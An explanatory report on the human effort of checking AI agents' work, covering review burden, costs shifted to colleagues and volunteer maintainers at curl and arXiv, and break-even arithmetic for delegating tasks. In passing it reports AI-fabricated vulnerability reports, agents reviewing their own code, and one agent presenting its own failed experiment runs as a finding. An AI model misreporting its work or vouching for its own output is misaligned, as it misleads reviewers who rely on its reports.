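# Checking the work of fast AI agents: review burden, handoffs and net effort

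## How agent work reaches the person who must check it

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task of many steps with little direction and returns a result, such as a change to a program, a report or an analysis. Someone then has to verify that the result is correct and fit for use. Verification can take anywhere from a few seconds, to run a test, to an afternoon with the source documents. The reviewer decides whether to accept the result, send it back or drop it. The author delegates the task and submits the result under their own name, even if the agent wrote all of it. One person can be both, but in software teams they are usually different people, so using an agent can save the author time but take up a colleague's.

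Most of the examples here and nearly all of the measurements come from software development, because programmers adopted these tools early and their work passes through systems that log every step. There are no such logs of how long a manager spends checking each page of a market report.

### From finishing a line to finishing a task

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) sorts AI coding tools into three generations. This classification is useful well outside economics because the generations differ in when a person looks at the work.

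Autocomplete came first. In June 2022 GitHub, a site that hosts much of the world's software, launched Copilot, which suggests the next stretch of code as the programmer types. The programmer reads each suggestion as it appears and accepts or ignores it. Writing and checking happen in the same few seconds, so it would seem odd to count the checking separately.

From early 2025, programmers could also use agents that they supervise live, which Demirer and colleagues call "sync" agents. The programmer describes a task, and the agent edits several files, runs the code and tries again when something fails. The programmer watches, reads intermediate results, approves proposed changes and stays responsible for fitting them into the larger program. This takes attention throughout, but by the end the programmer has seen how the code was developed.

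An "async" agent works alone. The person assigns a task, does something else, and comes back to a finished proposal, so all the checking happens at the end, on a result that nobody saw being made. Demirer and colleagues add that the boundary between async and supervised agents has blurred, since Codex and Claude Code, the coding agents of OpenAI and Anthropic, can run with or without live supervision. The distinction depends on how closely somebody supervises. In an office, an analyst who steers an agent through a spreadsheet step by step is supervising live, while one who asks for a report by Thursday is not.

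### One task from request to acceptance

In one invented case, an online shop charges the wrong tax on gift cards, and a programmer asks an agent to fix it. In another, a heat pump maker wants a report on the Polish market before a board meeting, and an analyst asks an agent to draft it.

The work starts with a request. The programmer writes an issue, which is an entry in the project's task list, and assigns it to the agent as they would to a colleague. The analyst writes a paragraph asking for ten pages on market size, competitors and subsidies. The programmer knows that older gift cards follow a different rule but doesn't say so, and the analyst doesn't mention that the board cares far more about existing houses than new ones.

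Demirer and colleagues describe how GitHub's agent starts up on a cloud machine, finds the relevant code, edits it, runs tests and saves the changes to a draft pull request. The agent preparing the market report searches, downloads, calculates and writes. Each agent settles dozens of small questions that the request left open.

The next step is the handoff, in which the work is passed on with the knowledge somebody needs to continue it. In software, the standard way to do this is a pull request, a proposed set of code changes submitted for review before it joins the main project. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, it puts the description, discussion, history of changes, automated test results and a line-by-line display of what changed in one place. The market report arrives as a file with no test results or history, and unless the agent cited its sources well, a reader can't tell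 whether a figure came from the national statistics office or a vendor's blog.

In code review, someone other than the author reads a pull request, and finding bugs is only one of the purposes. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski and colleagues, 2018) traces the practice at Google to an early employee, who said the main aim was to make developers write code that other developers could understand. The company also wanted more than one person to know each piece of code. So a reviewer who confirms only that the gift card fix works has done part of the job. If a team on GitHub requires a reviewer's approval, the person who asked the agent for the change cannot give it, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, so a second person must. The heat pump firm has no such rule. The analyst may check the figures or leave them to the manager, who may assume that the analyst already checked them.

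Rework is time people spend correcting or redoing work after somebody has submitted or accepted it. A GitHub reviewer can ask the agent for changes in a comment or make them by hand. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) describes an update after which the agent acts only when somebody with write access addresses it by name, so people can discuss its work without starting it again. Somebody must then review whatever the agent changes. When the manager asks where the growth figure on page four came from, an analyst who never checked has to find out.

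The cycle ends, at least for the moment, with acceptance, when the programmer merges the change into the main project or the report goes to the board. A person does not always make this decision alone. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a new option, off by default, that lets an AI reviewer (a system that examines submitted work and comments on it) give an approval that counts toward the required number. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI review. In the survey, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code that those agents wrote.

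### How good the work is when it arrives

In late 2026, a reviewer could perhaps skip checking a throwaway script, but not work held to a professional standard. The research group Epoch AI has been grading models on tasks its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, by the standard it applies to people. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored October's two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, at 65% on average. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the successors of both, and none met the employee standard. Epoch is one employer grading its own kind of work, so the percentage won't generalize well. But reviewers elsewhere will probably also receive reports that are mostly good without knowing which parts aren't.

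Agents do far better on narrower tasks, but their errors can be hard to notice. In *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, Galiani, López and Sosa (2026) gave six models 40 statistical programming tasks. The success rate rose from 84 to 97 percent when the models worked as agents that could run and revise their code, rather than as chatbots that only wrote it. The agents eliminated almost all the loud failures, where the script crashes or leaves out a result, but only about half the silent ones, where it runs and returns a wrong number. Most of the remaining failures are therefore silent. If the agent computes Polish market growth from the wrong column, the result looks like any other growth rate. A reviewer will find errors less often than before but still has to check just as much of the work.

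### Why reading used to keep up with writing

For years, code review kept pace with code writing, though nobody had planned it that way. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, says this happened because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. Whoever wrote the change had also weighed alternatives and rejected some, and the reviewer could ask them about any line that looked odd. Harjot Gill, the head of CodeRabbit, describes an earlier filter in an interview with Kerner. Because engineering time was expensive, product managers sorted through requests before anybody wrote code, so many ideas never reached a reviewer.

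Agents remove the speed advantage entirely. Osmani says they can write a thousand lines of often solid code in less time than it takes to read a paragraph. Half the respondents in Kerner's survey said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least a quarter since they adopted AI tools. Engineering Enablement's *What are code reviews even for* reports that at Meta, the amount of code in each change a person submits roughly doubled in a year. Agents also weaken Gill's filter, because trying an idea now takes about as much effort as discussing it.

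Whether agents also remove the author's understanding of a change depends on the author. Osmani describes Kun Chen, a developer working alone who ships around 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reading the code. Chen writes detailed plans first, so he understands the purpose of each change before the code exists, and he runs an automated check before anything merges. He also has no large team and no ten-year-old system to maintain, and Osmani warns against copying the method without those conditions.

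But an author doesn't have to take that trouble. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes et al., 2026) collected developers' complaints from online forums, including one from reviewers who felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Such a reviewer has no author's reasoning to check and must work out a rationale from scratch. Asking the agent helps somewhat, and it answers immediately, but it can't explain why the shop wanted older gift cards left alone if nobody told it. Osmani makes the related point that an agent's reasoning, which most tools discard, is about how to carry out the task and not whether it was the right task.

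The code itself also used to tell reviewers something about its author, since two hundred tidy lines meant that somebody had probably spent a day on them. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* that reviewers may no longer be able to infer effort, understanding or ownership from submitted code. They distinguish "reviewability" from correctness, because a correct change can still be hard to review if it comes with no rationale, no evidence and nobody to answer for it. A companion paper, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 239 practitioners using matched questions about human and AI pull requests. About 61% said they require more evidence for the AI ones. For AI pull requests, 55% said that reasoning through the critical cases themselves would be sufficient grounds for approval, compared with 29% for human ones. Unclear ownership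 was a reason to pause for 29% when the work came from AI, twice the share for human work.

Those are self-reports, and people tend to describe themselves as careful. The same paper cites an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions labelled as human or AI work. The label made no detectable difference, but greater complexity led developers to accept more of the wrong revisions. Reviewers may well believe that agent work needs closer reading without actually reading it more closely.

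### Effort, latency and rework

People who measure review use "review time" to mean different things. Review effort is the working time people spend verifying a result. Review latency is the elapsed time from submission to decision, including waiting.

Suppose the gift card fix is submitted for review on Monday at 10 a.m. The reviewer opens it on Wednesday, reads for 25 minutes and asks about the older cards. The author spends 15 minutes explaining the rule to the agent and checking the correction. The reviewer reads for another 10 minutes and approves the fix at 4 p.m. that day. Latency is 54 hours, review effort is 35 minutes and rework is 15 minutes. A less busy reviewer would reduce the latency to a few hours, but the review effort would stay the same. A reviewer who approved the fix without reading it would reduce both, but the shop would have to do the rework after customers noticed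 the problem.

In Google's records from before these tools existed, reviews took much longer to finish than reviewers spent working on them. Sadowski and colleagues found a median latency of under four hours for a whole review. The median developer spent 2.6 hours a week reviewing about four changes, which suggests roughly 40 minutes of attention for each. More than 80% of changes needed at most one round of corrections, and the median change was only 24 lines long.

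Meta (2022) describes tracking two of these quantities in its own review system. "Time In Review" is how long a change spends waiting on reviewers, and "Eyeball Time" is how long reviewers spend looking at it. Meta wanted to reduce the first and monitored the second as a safeguard, because pressure for speed can encourage reviewers to approve changes without reading them. A bot that reminded reviewers about neglected changes cut average Time In Review by 7% without requiring anyone to read faster. The article's claim that a shorter Time In Review means engineers spend significantly less time on reviews therefore doesn't follow.

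A much-quoted recent figure can also be mistaken for a measure of reviewing effort. Osmani cites data from Faros AI, a company that sells engineering analytics, in which median review duration rose by 441.5% as teams moved from low to high AI adoption. He attributes the rise to the work of reconstructing missing intent. That may explain some of it, but duration also includes the time changes spend in a queue, and in the same data the wait for a first review roughly doubled. Merges with no review rose by 31.3%, which doesn't suggest that all reviewers were reading for five times as long. Osmani doesn't separate reading time from waiting time, so the figure doesn't show how much harder the work became. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, are more careful, reporting longer review times, more changes sent back and more comments per review as separate results.

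### Three questions for anyone who delegates

Orosz (2026) reports in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* that management at Amazon's retail arm responded to a run of outages by requiring senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Senior engineers therefore had to review the work their colleagues produced with faster tools.

Better instructions before the agent starts, a written account of what it did and left undone, and automated checks of the routine parts may reduce the review burden, but each takes someone's time to set up.

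The measure of whether effort falls overall is net effort, the total time all the people involved spend to get a finished result of a given quality. If the analyst saves six hours on the Polish report and the manager spends two extra hours checking it, the firm is four hours ahead. That saving shrinks if the board asks about page four and someone has to spend time finding the answer.

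## Finding the checking work that falls on other people

An analyst who asked an agent for a report on the Polish market knows roughly how much time it saved, because last year's report on the Czech market took a full day and this one took two hours. The manager who checked the draft has nothing to compare. She read it and looked up two suspicious figures between meetings on Tuesday and Wednesday, and the firm has no timesheet code for that work. When the firm wants to know whether the new tool saves time, it will probably ask the people who use it, which leaves out the manager.

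Checking is also easy to miss because it already counts as part of somebody's job. Companies expect senior engineers to review code, so an extra half hour of review a day shows up only as slower progress on their own projects, if at all. Colleagues who take a quick look at something rarely record it. Some of the people who check agent work are outside the organisation that produced it, such as the maintainers of a free software library or the volunteers who screen papers for an archive. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* describes unreviewed AI submissions as externalizing their costs, which here means leaving the review work to other people.

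### Following one result

Calendars and timesheets won't show this work, so the way to find it is to follow a finished result from person to person.

1. Pick five or ten results that an agent produced a couple of months ago, so that late problems have had time to appear. Include some that a reviewer rejected, because people spent time on those too.
2. List everyone who touched each result. The comments on a pull request or the emails around a document give the first few names. Ask each of those people who else they went to, and carry on until no new names come up. People outside the organisation belong on the list.
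3. Ask each person what they did that the old process did not require, and how long it took. "Did you review it?" is a worse question, because they reviewed things before as well.
4. Ask what they postponed or skipped to make room.
5. Find a similar piece of work from before the agent and use its hours as the comparison.

For the Polish report, the answers might look like this (the figures are invented):

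| Who | What they did | Old process | With the agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Wrote the request, skimmed the draft, later traced a figure for the board | 8 h | 2 h 45 min | −5 h 15 min |
| Manager | Read the draft and checked its figures | 1 h | 3 h | +2 h |
| Finance colleague | Rebuilt the market-size table from official data | none | 1 h 15 min | +1 h 15 min |
| Trade association in Warsaw | Answered two emails about a growth rate | none | 30 min | +30 min |

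The analyst has saved more than five hours, but the firm as a whole has saved two, and the saving falls to an hour and a half when the trade association's time is included. Nobody would have thought to count the finance colleague's time without asking the manager who else had helped.

People remember durations badly, so a proper time-use study would be more accurate, but a rough guess at the finance colleague's time is closer to the truth than leaving it out. Comparing with the old process is just as important. The manager spent three hours on this report but would have spent one on any report, so the agent added only two. The best-known estimate of what bad AI work costs offices doesn't subtract the time the work would have taken anyway.

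### What the workslop survey measured

In September 2025, researchers from BetterUp, a workplace coaching company, and Stanford's Social Media Lab published a survey about "workslop", their name for AI-generated work that looks polished but lacks substance. BetterUp's methodology note describes an online survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers in August and September. Respondents read a definition of workslop but not the word itself, according to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025).

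Of those workers, 40% said they had received such work in the past month. They estimated that it made up 15.4% of what colleagues sent them, on average. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI "workslop"* adds that 54% of managers reported receiving it, compared with 38.5% of non-managers. Each incident took the recipient nearly two hours (1 hour 56 minutes, according to Axios). Using respondents' salaries, the researchers estimated that this time cost $186 a month per employee, and more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000.

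The survey covers ordinary office work, unlike most measurements of AI checking, but its evidence is weak. Respondents estimated their own time from memory, and an infuriating slide deck is easier to remember than a decent one. They also had to guess whether AI had produced it. Kate Niederhoffer, a co-author of the survey, is a vice president at BetterUp Labs, and BetterUp's infographic on the findings ends by presenting the company's coaching platform as the remedy. BetterUp's article gives two sample sizes, 1,004 in the text and 1,150 in a footnote.

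The yearly total also shows that "per employee" is misleading. If all 10,000 people cost $186 a month, the total would be about $22 million. The actual figure of about $9 million is right only if the $186 applies to the 40% who received workslop, so the average over the whole workforce is about $75 a month.

A bigger problem is that the $186 covers all the time recipients spent, including time the task would have needed anyway. BetterUp's article reports that dealing with an incident takes about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had done the work themselves. Alex Liebscher, a research scientist at the company, gave the same figure to Jacobs, a journalist writing for an accountancy magazine, but described it as the extra time compared with the sender not using AI. Twenty minutes is a little over a sixth of the 1 hour 56 minutes, and the same fraction of $186 is about $32. The company of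 10,000 would then lose about $1.5 million a year instead of $9 million.

Whether $32 or $186 is the better figure depends on whose cost is being measured. If the sender would otherwise have spent 96 minutes doing the job properly, sending workslop passed those 96 minutes to a colleague and added 20 more. The firm loses 20 minutes, but the colleague loses nearly two hours. Liebscher's wording also fits a case where the colleague would have spent 96 minutes fixing a human draft anyway, in which case the colleague also loses only 20 minutes. BetterUp doesn't say which case respondents had in mind, and they were guessing at what would have happened otherwise.

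Neither figure shows whether AI saves an office time overall. The survey covered bad work, so it didn't measure the hours saved by the other 85% of what people received. The procedure above would include those hours because it starts from a sample of results rather than from complaints.

### When experienced developers review more

Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, studied Microsoft-owned open-source projects using GitHub's records of who wrote and who reviewed each change. The results are dated because they cover the year before and the year after June 2021, when GitHub gave selected users a preview of Copilot, which was then an autocomplete tool, not an agent.

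The Copilot preview officially supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. Xu and colleagues compared projects in those languages with projects in others, such as Java and C++, and treated any difference in how the two groups changed as Copilot's effect. The method works if both groups would have changed alike without Copilot. The data covered 2,755 projects and 1,699 contributors. They counted the quarter of contributors who had been most active beforehand as "core".

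A manager looking at total output would have seen only that projects in the supported languages received more code. But the core contributors reviewed 6.5% more pull requests and made 19% fewer commits (saved sets of changes) of their own, while the least active contributors made 43.5% more commits. Pull requests also needed slightly more correction after submission, with follow-up commits rising 2.4%.

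Xu and colleagues could not see who used Copilot. They say access during the preview went mainly to Microsoft and GitHub employees and to maintainers of popular projects, so it is odd that the least active contributors gained most. They also counted reviews but did not time them. A 6.5% rise in reviewing doesn't seem enough to explain a 19% fall in coding unless each review took much longer, so something else may have drawn the core contributors away from coding. It's plausible that reviewing moved toward experienced people, but the size of the effect is doubtful, even for 2021.

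*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 37,623 pull requests from five commercial coding agents and from matched human contributors through 90 days of maintenance. No agent's code needed more maintenance per line than the humans' code. Maintainers reversed changes by one agent, Codex, half as often as human changes, and changes by another, Devin, 1.3 times as often. So agents' code is often no worse than people's. But if an agent doubles the number of lines, total maintenance doubles even when maintenance per line stays the same. The study does not show whether reviewers can keep up with the volume.

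Skipping the review may only postpone the work. Across 177 projects, *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) found that each 10-point rise in the share of code merged without review was associated with about 6% more maintenance of agent code later. Projects that skip reviews may be careless in other ways too, so the missing reviews may not be the whole cause. Still, anyone tracing the effort a change took has reason to wait a couple of months before asking who worked on it, because the person who repairs it may not be the person who merged it.

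### Reports that arrive from strangers

curl is a free program and software library for moving data across the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has written about its security reports for years, and his blog is probably the best public record of what AI has done to a small team of reviewers.

Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (September 2025) described a seven-person security team that received three or four reports a week. Assessing each one took from hours to several days and usually involved several people. Many reports at the time were fabricated by AI. Stenberg's slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (October 2026), examine one in which the faulty function, the crash and the debugging session were all made up. On February 1, 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports,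 hoping to deter junk reports.

Over the following months the junk reports almost disappeared, but the workload grew. Stenberg writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports from March onward were mostly good and arrived at about twice the 2025 rate. By May the team was getting more than one a day, four to five times as many as in 2024, according to his *The pressure* (2026). For each report, somebody has to verify the claim and judge how serious it is. If the flaw is real, they also have to write a patch, work out when the flaw entered the code, draft a public advisory and correspond with the person who reported it. Stenberg already worked about 50 hours in a normal week on curl, and he was spending nearly every day on these reports. In an October issue of his newsletter, *Daniel's week* (2026), he describes a period of about ten new reports a day.

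According to the slides, better reports take longer to process. A maintainer can dismiss a report about an invented function in minutes but has to work through a plausible flaw. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg complains that reports now run to hundreds of lines each and often repeat themselves, though he won't call them slop because they are usually accurate.

The slides also quote an example from the firm Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having engineers sort through them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, before any fixes. A sensible team might not spend half an hour on every finding, but the $315 bill seen by whoever approves the scan doesn't include the sorting.

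People also sent poor work long before AI. In 2024, before AI reports became a problem, the curl team confirmed only about 15 or 16% of reports as real vulnerabilities. By April 2026 the rate was back at that level or slightly above it, although more of the rejected reports now point to an ordinary bug. But at that rate, the team has about 85 reports to turn down when it receives 100, and about 380 when it receives 450. In Entrepreneur's *AI-Generated Workslop Is a $9 Million Productivity Problem, Say Stanford Researchers*, Jeff Hancock, who leads the Stanford lab behind the workslop survey, explains the growth by saying that useless content used to take effort to produce and now takes very little. An organisation measuring its own checking work should therefore count only the increase in bad work over what it received before AI.

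A count of the extra work should also include what it achieves. Many of the reports to curl lead to real fixes, and reporters now often include a working demonstration of the problem, which used to be hard to produce. Everyone who uses curl benefits, but a handful of maintainers do the reviewing. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) calls this kind of imbalance a tragedy of the commons, in which each person gains by drawing on a shared resource until it runs short. Here the resource is reviewers' time, which was scarce even before AI. In an informal poll on social media, people from the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python and about two dozen other projects told Stenberg they see the same trend.

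The maintainers have responded mostly by limiting what they accept. In *curl summer of bliss* (2026), Stenberg announced that the project would take no vulnerability reports in July so that people could rest. Since October 26, reports of low or medium severity go on a public list where anybody can help. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) admits that this will spread the work on each report over more people without reducing it, and will give attackers slightly more time to use a flaw before the fix ships.

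curl also now allows each contributor only two open pull requests at a time. Stenberg suspects that some contributors paste in long AI explanations because they don't understand the change their agent made. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* asks people to explain the problem briefly in their own words and to spend a few extra minutes doing it. That hands a little of the work back to the sender.

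### Rationing the time of volunteer moderators

Scientists have run into the same problem with arXiv, a free online archive where they post papers, usually before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that each submission meets basic standards. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that monthly submissions roughly doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

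Since October 1, a researcher may submit up to two papers to arXiv per calendar month and have up to three under consideration at once. Boboris presents the limit as a stopgap. Writing a paper used to take long enough that few people submitted very many, and moderators dealt individually with those who did. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026), a reporter at 404 Media, that a fairly small share of authors send many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. Good papers can wait days or weeks as a result, so the researchers who wrote them belong on the list of people the extra checking burdens, even though they do none of it.

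Other archives have had to do something similar. SocArXiv, which serves the social sciences, turned away most papers on AI for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), says one reason was to relieve the moderators.

So far the cap hasn't reduced the total number of submissions to arXiv. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) counted about 42,000 new papers in October, more than in September, though one month is a weak test. The cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to its other authors, and the blogger telescoper (2026) immediately predicted that large groups would avoid the limit by taking turns submitting. Much of the growth may also come from people who submit only one or two papers a month, whom the cap doesn't affect.

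Avasthi (2026) objects to the principle of such a cap, because it makes the amount of science entering the record each month depend on the hours volunteers can spare, when it should depend on how much science is being done. Researchers who use AI well can get from a question to a result in days, and rejected papers count toward the limit too. Avasthi has a point, because a cap on numbers applies equally to careful and careless papers. But if good papers were already waiting weeks, moderators' time was limiting what entered the record before October, and the heaviest submitters were taking most of that time. Under the cap, a researcher with three sound papers ready in October has to hold one back until November.

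## Working out whether a task is worth delegating

The heat pump firm could fill in its table for the Polish report only after the work was finished. An analyst needs an estimate before writing the next request, and four rough numbers are enough for a single task.

### The break-even rule

Let h be the time the task would take to do by hand, s the time to specify it for the agent, r the time to check the result and p the chance that the result is good. Assume for now that the check always gives the right verdict, and that after a failure somebody does the whole task by hand. Delegating costs s + r every time, plus another h in the failed cases, which are a share 1 − p of the total. Subtracting all of that from h leaves

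saving = p × h − s − r

so delegation pays when p is greater than (s + r) / h.

A three-hour task that needs 15 minutes of specifying and 45 minutes of checking has h = 180, s = 15 and r = 45. Delegating it saves time on average only if p exceeds 60/180, or one third. The average saving is about 23 minutes at p = 0.46 and about 82 minutes at p = 0.79, but at p = 0.25 delegating loses an average of 15 minutes.

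These are minutes of human work, whoever does it. The time the manager spends checking the analyst's report belongs in r. The time a result spends in a reviewer's queue doesn't count, and neither does the agent's running time, because people can do something else meanwhile. If somebody writes standing instructions that serve fifty tasks, s for each task should include a fiftieth of the time spent writing them.

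### Where the success rates come from

The three values of p come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, which measures how the company's own researchers use agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents working without human intervention in October completed an estimated 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In March the rate was 23%, and delegating the three-hour task above would have lost 19 minutes.

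The other two rates come from *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), which reports a 79% success rate for monitoring model training and a 75% failure rate for complex inference code, the software that runs a trained model. These rates are for kinds of work and aren't specific to three-hour tasks, so the 82 minutes saved and the 15 lost are only illustrations. If a person takes 20 minutes to check a training run, for example, a 79% success rate saves 16 minutes, and writing the request uses up 15 of them before anyone checks the agent's work.

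Longer tasks fail more often but can still be better to delegate. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. With h = 360, an agent that succeeds 35% of the time spares people 126 minutes of work on average. If specifying and checking still take an hour, the net saving is 66 minutes, nearly three times that on the shorter task. If they take two hours because there is twice as much to read, the net saving is only 6 minutes.

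All these rates cover tasks that researchers chose to delegate. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed over the period, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. A team that starts giving agents everything should expect lower success rates. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's previous report, in September, left uncertain outcomes out of its success charts. If the 46% figure also excludes them, and a fifth of all outcomes were uncertain and were actually failures, the true rate would be 37% and the saving about 6 minutes.

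Other companies' percentages may not fit the rule. Anthropic reports that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, but according to The Rundown AI, "led" means that Claude completed most of a task under human supervision. The rule would need to include the time people spent supervising.

### What the agent costs

The rule also leaves out the agent's bill, which used to be small enough to ignore. The Rundown AI reports a median of $2,400 of agent use per researcher per day at OpenAI in October, at the prices outside customers pay. In early September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*, put typical use at around $600. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users now reach $23,000 a day. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson estimates how fast the total has been growing.

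Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, so an hour of agent time costs roughly $53. This is only a rough guide because it divides a median by an average. In a firm where an hour of staff time costs $100, the 23-minute saving is worth $38, and running an agent for 45 minutes at OpenAI's rate would cancel that saving. A market report probably needs much less computing than AI research does, but the firm would need to check its bill to be sure.

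At $100 an hour, $2,400 would buy 24 hours of somebody's time. Nobody can save that much of their own work in a day, so an ordinary firm paying list prices could justify the spending only if the agents also did valuable work that would otherwise go undone. But OpenAI's researchers cost far more than $100 an hour, and OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices. The researchers also seem to value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

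### When every result needs repair

The results of Epoch AI's tests of agents on its own staff's work look much worse than OpenAI's figures. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October test covered 11 tasks. The leading models' 65% score is the share of items they satisfied on a grading checklist, not an estimate of p. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. In the November test, Hong still found no model that met the employee standard.

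By that standard p is zero, and the rule gives a loss of an hour on every three-hour task. But the rule holds only if people throw failed work away, and often they can repair it. If a repair takes f minutes, the saving is h − s − r − (1 − p) × f. With p = 0, that is 120 − f minutes, so delegation still saves time if the repair takes less than two hours.

The failures Epoch reported show how much f can vary. Fable 5.1 put too much information in a graphic, which a designer could probably simplify fairly quickly. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment but set the tested models' output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Fixing this would mean rerunning the experiment and rewriting the conclusions, which might well take longer than starting from scratch.

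OpenAI and Epoch also used different standards. OpenAI's researchers picked the tasks and needed something they could use in their own work, while Epoch fixed its list in advance and applied its employee standard. Anyone estimating p must first decide what counts as good. Fable 5.1 did meet Epoch's standard on one task, making basic charts. It can usually make an acceptable one on the first try, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

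### Failures that get past the reviewer

The calculation so far assumes that the check is always right. Suppose instead that it misses one failure in ten, and that finding each missed failure and dealing with the consequences takes 1,800 minutes (30 hours). At p = 0.46, 54% of results are failures, so 5.4% of all results are wrong but accepted. Each of these takes 1,620 minutes more than the 180 needed to redo the task straight away. That adds an average of about 87 minutes per task, which turns the 23-minute saving into a loss of about 65 minutes.

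The success rate needed to break even rises from 33% to 65%. If p stays at 0.46, the reviewer has to catch more than 97% of failures for delegation to save time. Reading faster is risky for the same reason. Cutting the check from 45 minutes to 20 saves 25 minutes, but that saving is lost if the reviewer misses about three more failures in every hundred.

A missed failure does the most harm when other work depends on it. On October 6, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI found in the project's revision history that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work built on it. OpenAI revised fourteen others the same day. Readers caught a problem in the manuscripts within a day, but a wrong growth rate in a board paper could distort a factory investment for a year.

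A fair comparison also includes the time-consuming mistakes people make. If work done by hand contains a 1,800-minute mistake one time in twenty, the manual version takes 270 minutes on average instead of 180. Delegation also takes longer, because somebody still does about half the tasks by hand after rejecting the agent's version, but the average time lost by delegating falls from 65 minutes to about 18. Few teams know how often their own work is wrong, so they tend to leave their own mistakes out of the comparison.

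### Asking the agent to try again

After a failure, the person can also send the task back to the agent, and the same rule applies with new numbers. If explaining what went wrong takes 5 minutes and checking again takes 45, a retry saves time on average when its chance of success is above 50/180, or 28%. If the chance is still 46%, each retry saves 33 minutes on average.

That calculation is optimistic because it treats the attempts as independent, when a failure is evidence that the task is hard for the agent. If the agent is given 50 easy tasks, on which it succeeds 90% of the time, and 50 hard ones, on which it succeeds 2% of the time, it completes 45 easy tasks and one hard one on the first attempt, which gives the same 46% as before. Of the 54 failures, 49 are hard tasks, so a second attempt at all 54 would succeed only about 10% of the time, and each retry would lose about 32 minutes.

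A retry can also do better than the first attempt if the person knows what went wrong. An agent that got the gift card tax wrong because nobody mentioned the rule for older cards will probably get it right once it is told the rule. Retrying with the same instructions calls for more caution.

Retries also give wrong results more chances to be accepted. If the reviewer misses one failure in ten and sends work back until something passes, the share of tasks that end with a wrong result accepted rises from 5.4% with a single attempt to 10.5%, even if the attempts are independent.

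OpenAI used the optimistic assumption in GDPval, a benchmark it published in September 2025. Models produced documents, spreadsheets and presentations of the kinds professionals make in 44 occupations, and experts compared them with human work without knowing which was which. The models are long out of date, but the method is still useful because it counts the reviewer's time. A professional took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 worked about 90 times faster than the professional, and its results were good enough about 39% of the time. When OpenAI added the time for one review, and for doing the task by hand after a failure, the whole process was only 1.12 times faster than the professional working alone. If the professional kept asking for new attempts until one was good, it was 1.39 times faster.

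The second figure assumes that GPT-5 had a 39% chance of success on every attempt, even after repeated failures. Neither figure includes the time spent writing the request, because GDPval's tasks came with full instructions and the necessary files. The 1.12 speedup saves 44 minutes on a task of nearly seven hours, so a professional who needed 45 minutes to write those instructions would have saved no time. The calculation also leaves out the consequences of mistakes that the reviewer misses.

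### When checking is quicker than doing

In the worked example, checking takes a quarter as long as doing the task. That ratio often determines whether a task is worth delegating, and it varies more between tasks than the success rate does.

Checking is quick when somebody can compare the result with a known answer or run a test. For the gift card fix, the programmer can list a few purchases with the correct tax for each and let a program compare them. If the list already exists and this cuts the check from 45 minutes to 5, the required success rate falls from 33% to 11%. An agent that succeeds only a quarter of the time then saves an average of 25 minutes per task instead of losing 15. But a wrong fix can pass if the list leaves out cases that matter, such as older gift cards. Mathematicians can go further with formal proofs, which a program checks step by step.

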